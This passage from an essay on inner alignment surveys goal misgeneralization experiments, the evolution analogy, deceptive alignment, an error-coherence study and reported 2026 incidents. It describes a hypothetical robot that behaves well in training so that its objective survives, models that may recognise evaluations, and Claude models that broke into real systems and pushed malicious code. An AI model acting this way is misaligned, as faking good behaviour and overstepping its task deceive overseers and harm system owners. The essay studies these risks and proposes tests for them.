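points per level on average. Rohin Shah and colleagues also replicated the failure, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. So underdetermination can be cheap to fix when developers know which two features to separate, though here they knew because they had designed the confusion themselves.

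Other tests gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They also built the world of chests and scarce keys, with twice as many chests as keys in training. When they reversed this ratio, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

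The beetles show some competence too, since they find the bottle and climb onto it. A trap differs from a misgeneralized goal mainly in how much competence survives and how flexible it is. A beetle repeats one courtship routine, while the CoinRun agent gets past obstacle arrangements it has never seen. But a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" could also handle many new levels.

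### Whether a wrong goal requires an inner optimizer

The agents in these experiments were feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one step to the next, so they couldn't learn during a level that the coin had moved. Nobody has shown that they compared possible routes. Matthew Barnett, who first suggested the environment with keys and chests, has argued that harmful generalization does not require internal search. A set of if-then rules could fit the training levels and then lead an agent competently to the wrong place.

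Shah and colleagues likewise define the failure by behaviour, not by what goes on inside the network. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned in training to follow a partner that knew the order. When they later paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following even though it was losing reward. Following a partner is simple enough that it could have been a habit.

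Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does require the behaviour to look goal-directed. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward R, and in the other it is a "device" d that follows a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

η(R) and η(d) are how plausible each reward R or rule d was before the path was observed. If the agent scores badly and the first number is larger on average, its goal has misgeneralized.

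Suppose the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that wanted the coin would do this with probability 0.02, and one that wanted to reach the end would do it with probability 0.6. If the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, p_agent is 0.31, and a goal-directed agent that took this path is about 97% likely to have wanted to reach the end. Suppose also that the rule "go right and jump" would produce the path with probability 0.6, and that no other rule would produce it. If that rule had a prior plausibility of 1%, p_device is 0.006, and the behaviour counts as goal-directed. At 60%, p_device is 0.36, and the same behaviour counts as a device's. The classification depends on the rule's prior plausibility, so the definition can't show that CoinRun agents are inner optimizers to someone who already thought they were following a rule.

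It is also unclear where in the network the CoinRun agent's objective lies. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the critic, which estimated future reward. The actions followed a direction, while the critic's estimates also depended on a location. Someone who inspected only the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

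Internal search would still make failures worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. A robot with only a habit of vacuuming floors would leave the plant alone, unless the soil looked like a dirty floor.

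Developers can foresee the habit's failures by asking what else looks like a dirty floor. For the searching robot, they need to know its objective and think of every way to achieve it, including ways that never came up in training. If they fix one failure, the robot might just switch to another that achieves the same objective. But CoinRun provides no evidence that its agents search.

An inner alignment argument can therefore predict competent behaviour toward the wrong end without assuming an inner optimizer, but it then gives much less reason to expect a resourceful adversary.

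### Evolution as an existence proof

Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison between evolution and training an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. People who decide not to have children show that selection by one criterion can produce optimizers that pursue others, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues also note that training sets each weight directly, whereas evolution can change the brain only through DNA. That indirect route may favour compact general methods such as search.

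In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes breaks the analogy into three claims. An automated search finds the AI's algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the finished algorithm can think without further input from the search. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true of an AI with general, human-level abilities. Automated design works best for algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but take a lot of compute to run, so Byrnes expects people to keep writing them.

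MesaNet supports Byrnes's view because its solver was written by hand. The bandit network counts against it on a small scale, because nobody wrote the rule by which it adapts. Byrnes thought that meta-learning work mostly adjusted a few settings of human-designed algorithms, which doesn't describe that network well. In an update, Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 could be called a learning algorithm of a sort, but doubted that it was the right sort for general intelligence. Byrnes's objection doesn't make inner alignment easier, since Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems whether people or automated searches design the learning algorithm.

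Quintin Pope, another critic, objects to the usual example of people who love ice cream although too much of it is bad for them. In the standard account, evolution trained humans in one environment, and their goals went wrong in another. Pope points out that people learn to like ice cream by eating it, so our ancestors did not already have a craving for it before it was invented. A modern person's brain has learned in modern conditions, so the example resembles a new training run more than a trained network in an unfamiliar setting.

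Pope is right about the taste for ice cream itself, but that taste depends on an older standard, that sweet and fatty food is rewarding. People inherited this standard from ancestors for whom it worked, and they now use it to learn what to eat in supermarkets. A network with frozen weights could be in the same position if its weights contain a standard and it uses that standard to learn through changes in its activations.

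The better biological parallel depends on the network. The feedforward CoinRun agent is like an organism with evolved plasticity. Its weights fix a response to every screen, and nothing that happens in a level can revise that response. We should expect it to fall into traps repeatably, and more training in the new conditions should correct this. The bandit network is more like an evolved learner. Its closest counterparts are Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures, which used inherited evaluations to train their own behaviour. A system of this kind could acquire new skills after training and apply them to whatever rates highly by its own standard, even where its developers would want something else. Arguments that start from human evolution depend on this second parallel, which evidence of plasticity alone doesn't establish.

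### Good behaviour as a means to something else

In deceptive alignment, an inner optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well because it understands that training would otherwise change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The robot has two training episodes, then three more in which its weights can't change. If it goes to B in a training episode, training will replace its objective with reaching A. A robot that knew all this could go to B immediately and get there once, or go to A twice and then to B three times.

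The robot would also have to expect that someone will run it after training. If it gives this a probability of q, waiting is worth 3q visits to B, so it should wait only if q is greater than 1/3. With 300 episodes after training instead of three, it should wait if q is greater than 1/300. An optimizer with a sufficiently long-term objective could therefore have a reason to behave well even if it thought it had only a small chance of acting freely.

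Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions. The optimizer's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The bandit network is far from meeting these conditions, since there is no sign that its preference for 1s extends beyond the current machine. Current language models could easily meet the second condition, since their training text describes how companies train language models. It is much less clear whether any of them has an objective that extends across changes to its weights.

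More training might not remove the wrong objective, because the optimizer already earns the full reward. The optimizer would have learned the base objective only as a fact about the world, and training would do little to make it the optimizer's goal.

Deceptive alignment is hard to test for because it predicts good behaviour in tests. For example, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized an evaluation. Even if the models recognized the evaluation, that wouldn't amount to deceptive alignment. Training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, and a model could learn this pattern without a long-term objective.

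### Whether capable models fail coherently

If inner objectives were behind the failures of capable models, we'd expect those failures to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

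Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. The first always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. Measured by squared error, its bias² is 0.72 and its variance is 0.48, so its incoherence is 0.48/1.2, or 0.4. The second spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. Its total error is also 1.2, but its bias² is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its incoherence is 0.6. An agent that ran past the coin on every attempt would have an incoherence of 0.

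Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

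In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a hand-written optimizer as it moved step by step toward the minimum of a quadratic function. Both bias and variance fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell faster. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the transformers learned only to predict the optimizer's next step, so they might have copied its moves without representing its objective.

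The paper suggests that random errors build up over many actions unless something corrects them. One way to correct them is to average several answers. If the less coherent model in the example averaged eight attempts, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.09 and its incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.16. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, but it can check its work, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help too. Incoherence may therefore result partly from how people currently run these models.

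These results are good evidence that the models' mistakes on difficult tasks are often erratic, but weaker evidence about misaligned goals. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong in a different way each time might still pursue the same bad end whenever it could, and exam questions give it few chances to do so. The language models tested also date from 2025. Hägele and colleagues note that bias can come from a model departing from its training objective or from that objective differing from what its designers intended. They chose tasks with little of the second problem, and worry that it would account for most of the errors of very capable models where the training objective is badly specified.

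Some recent incidents look more coherent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. These figures don't give a failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

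Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the Mythos 5 attack partly to poor operational security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On that account, the models were competently pursuing a goal that came from the prompt. The incidents are evidence that a model can give too little weight to everything outside its task, which is dangerous whether or not the model has a goal of its own.

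Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour, but admits that the models may recognize evaluations more often than the company thinks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

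The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its reasoning still matters here because a model with a bad objective but too little ability to act on it would get the same low risk rating as a model with a good objective. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

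### What each view would have developers test

If an optimizer must search internally, the claim that training can produce inner optimizers is substantial and has only modest support, mostly from Sokoban and chess. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun doesn't support it. But where a network does search, this view gives the strongest reasons to expect its competence to persist in new conditions. It also makes deceptive alignment easy to understand, because comparing the consequences of good and bad behaviour is a search over plans. Developers should therefore look inside networks for candidate plans and for whatever ranks them, then try to change the ranking without damaging the planning. They could also train on narrower tasks, which should reduce the benefit of search. If they found no search, they would have less reason to fear that a network would pursue a wrong objective resourcefully, but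 it could still misgeneralize, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

If steering is enough, very many networks are inner optimizers, and the first premise is true but not alarming. The premises about underdetermination and persistent competence then concern the target that a system moves toward, and CoinRun is direct evidence for both. The premise about instrumental good behaviour gets weaker, because most systems that steer, such as thermostats, have no model of their training. The natural tests are behavioural. For example, Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, and their results favoured heading right. Developers could also block an agent's usual route and see which outcome it still reaches. It is important to test for unintended outcomes as well as the intended one, because a failure would be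 hard to stop if the agent could reach a wrong target from many starting points.

The view that a learning algorithm runs in the activations changes the argument more. On this view, training produces a learner, and the training data don't fully determine the standard by which it learns. The learner could then become more competent in new conditions, not just stay competent. It might also discover facts about its own training partway through a long task, so a model that had no reason to behave deceptively at the start could conceivably acquire one later. This is speculative, but short tests at the start of a task would miss it. Developers who hold this view should run long episodes and repeat the same tests late in them. They should also separate signals that always coincided in training, such as the bandit network's payout and light, and use devaluation to check whether what the model learns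 changes with the value of the outcome.

On the view that adaptation is only conditioning on evidence, a network's ability to adapt does not support the first premise, because any good policy would adapt. The rest of the argument still holds when restated in terms of evidence. Every training level had the coin at the right end, so going right was a correct response to everything the CoinRun agent had seen, and its error was to treat a new kind of level as a familiar one. A network should stay competent only where new conditions resemble its training tasks, as with the simulated ant that could walk forward but not backward. Developers should therefore look for features that always occur together in the training data and add examples that separate them, such as CoinRun levels with the coin placed at random.

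A network that conditions on evidence could also look deceptive without having an inner optimizer. If training rewarded restraint only when there were recognizable signs of a test, the network could learn to show restraint only when those signs are present. Developers could check for this by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in the signs of a test, and comparing how often it does harm with and without those signs.
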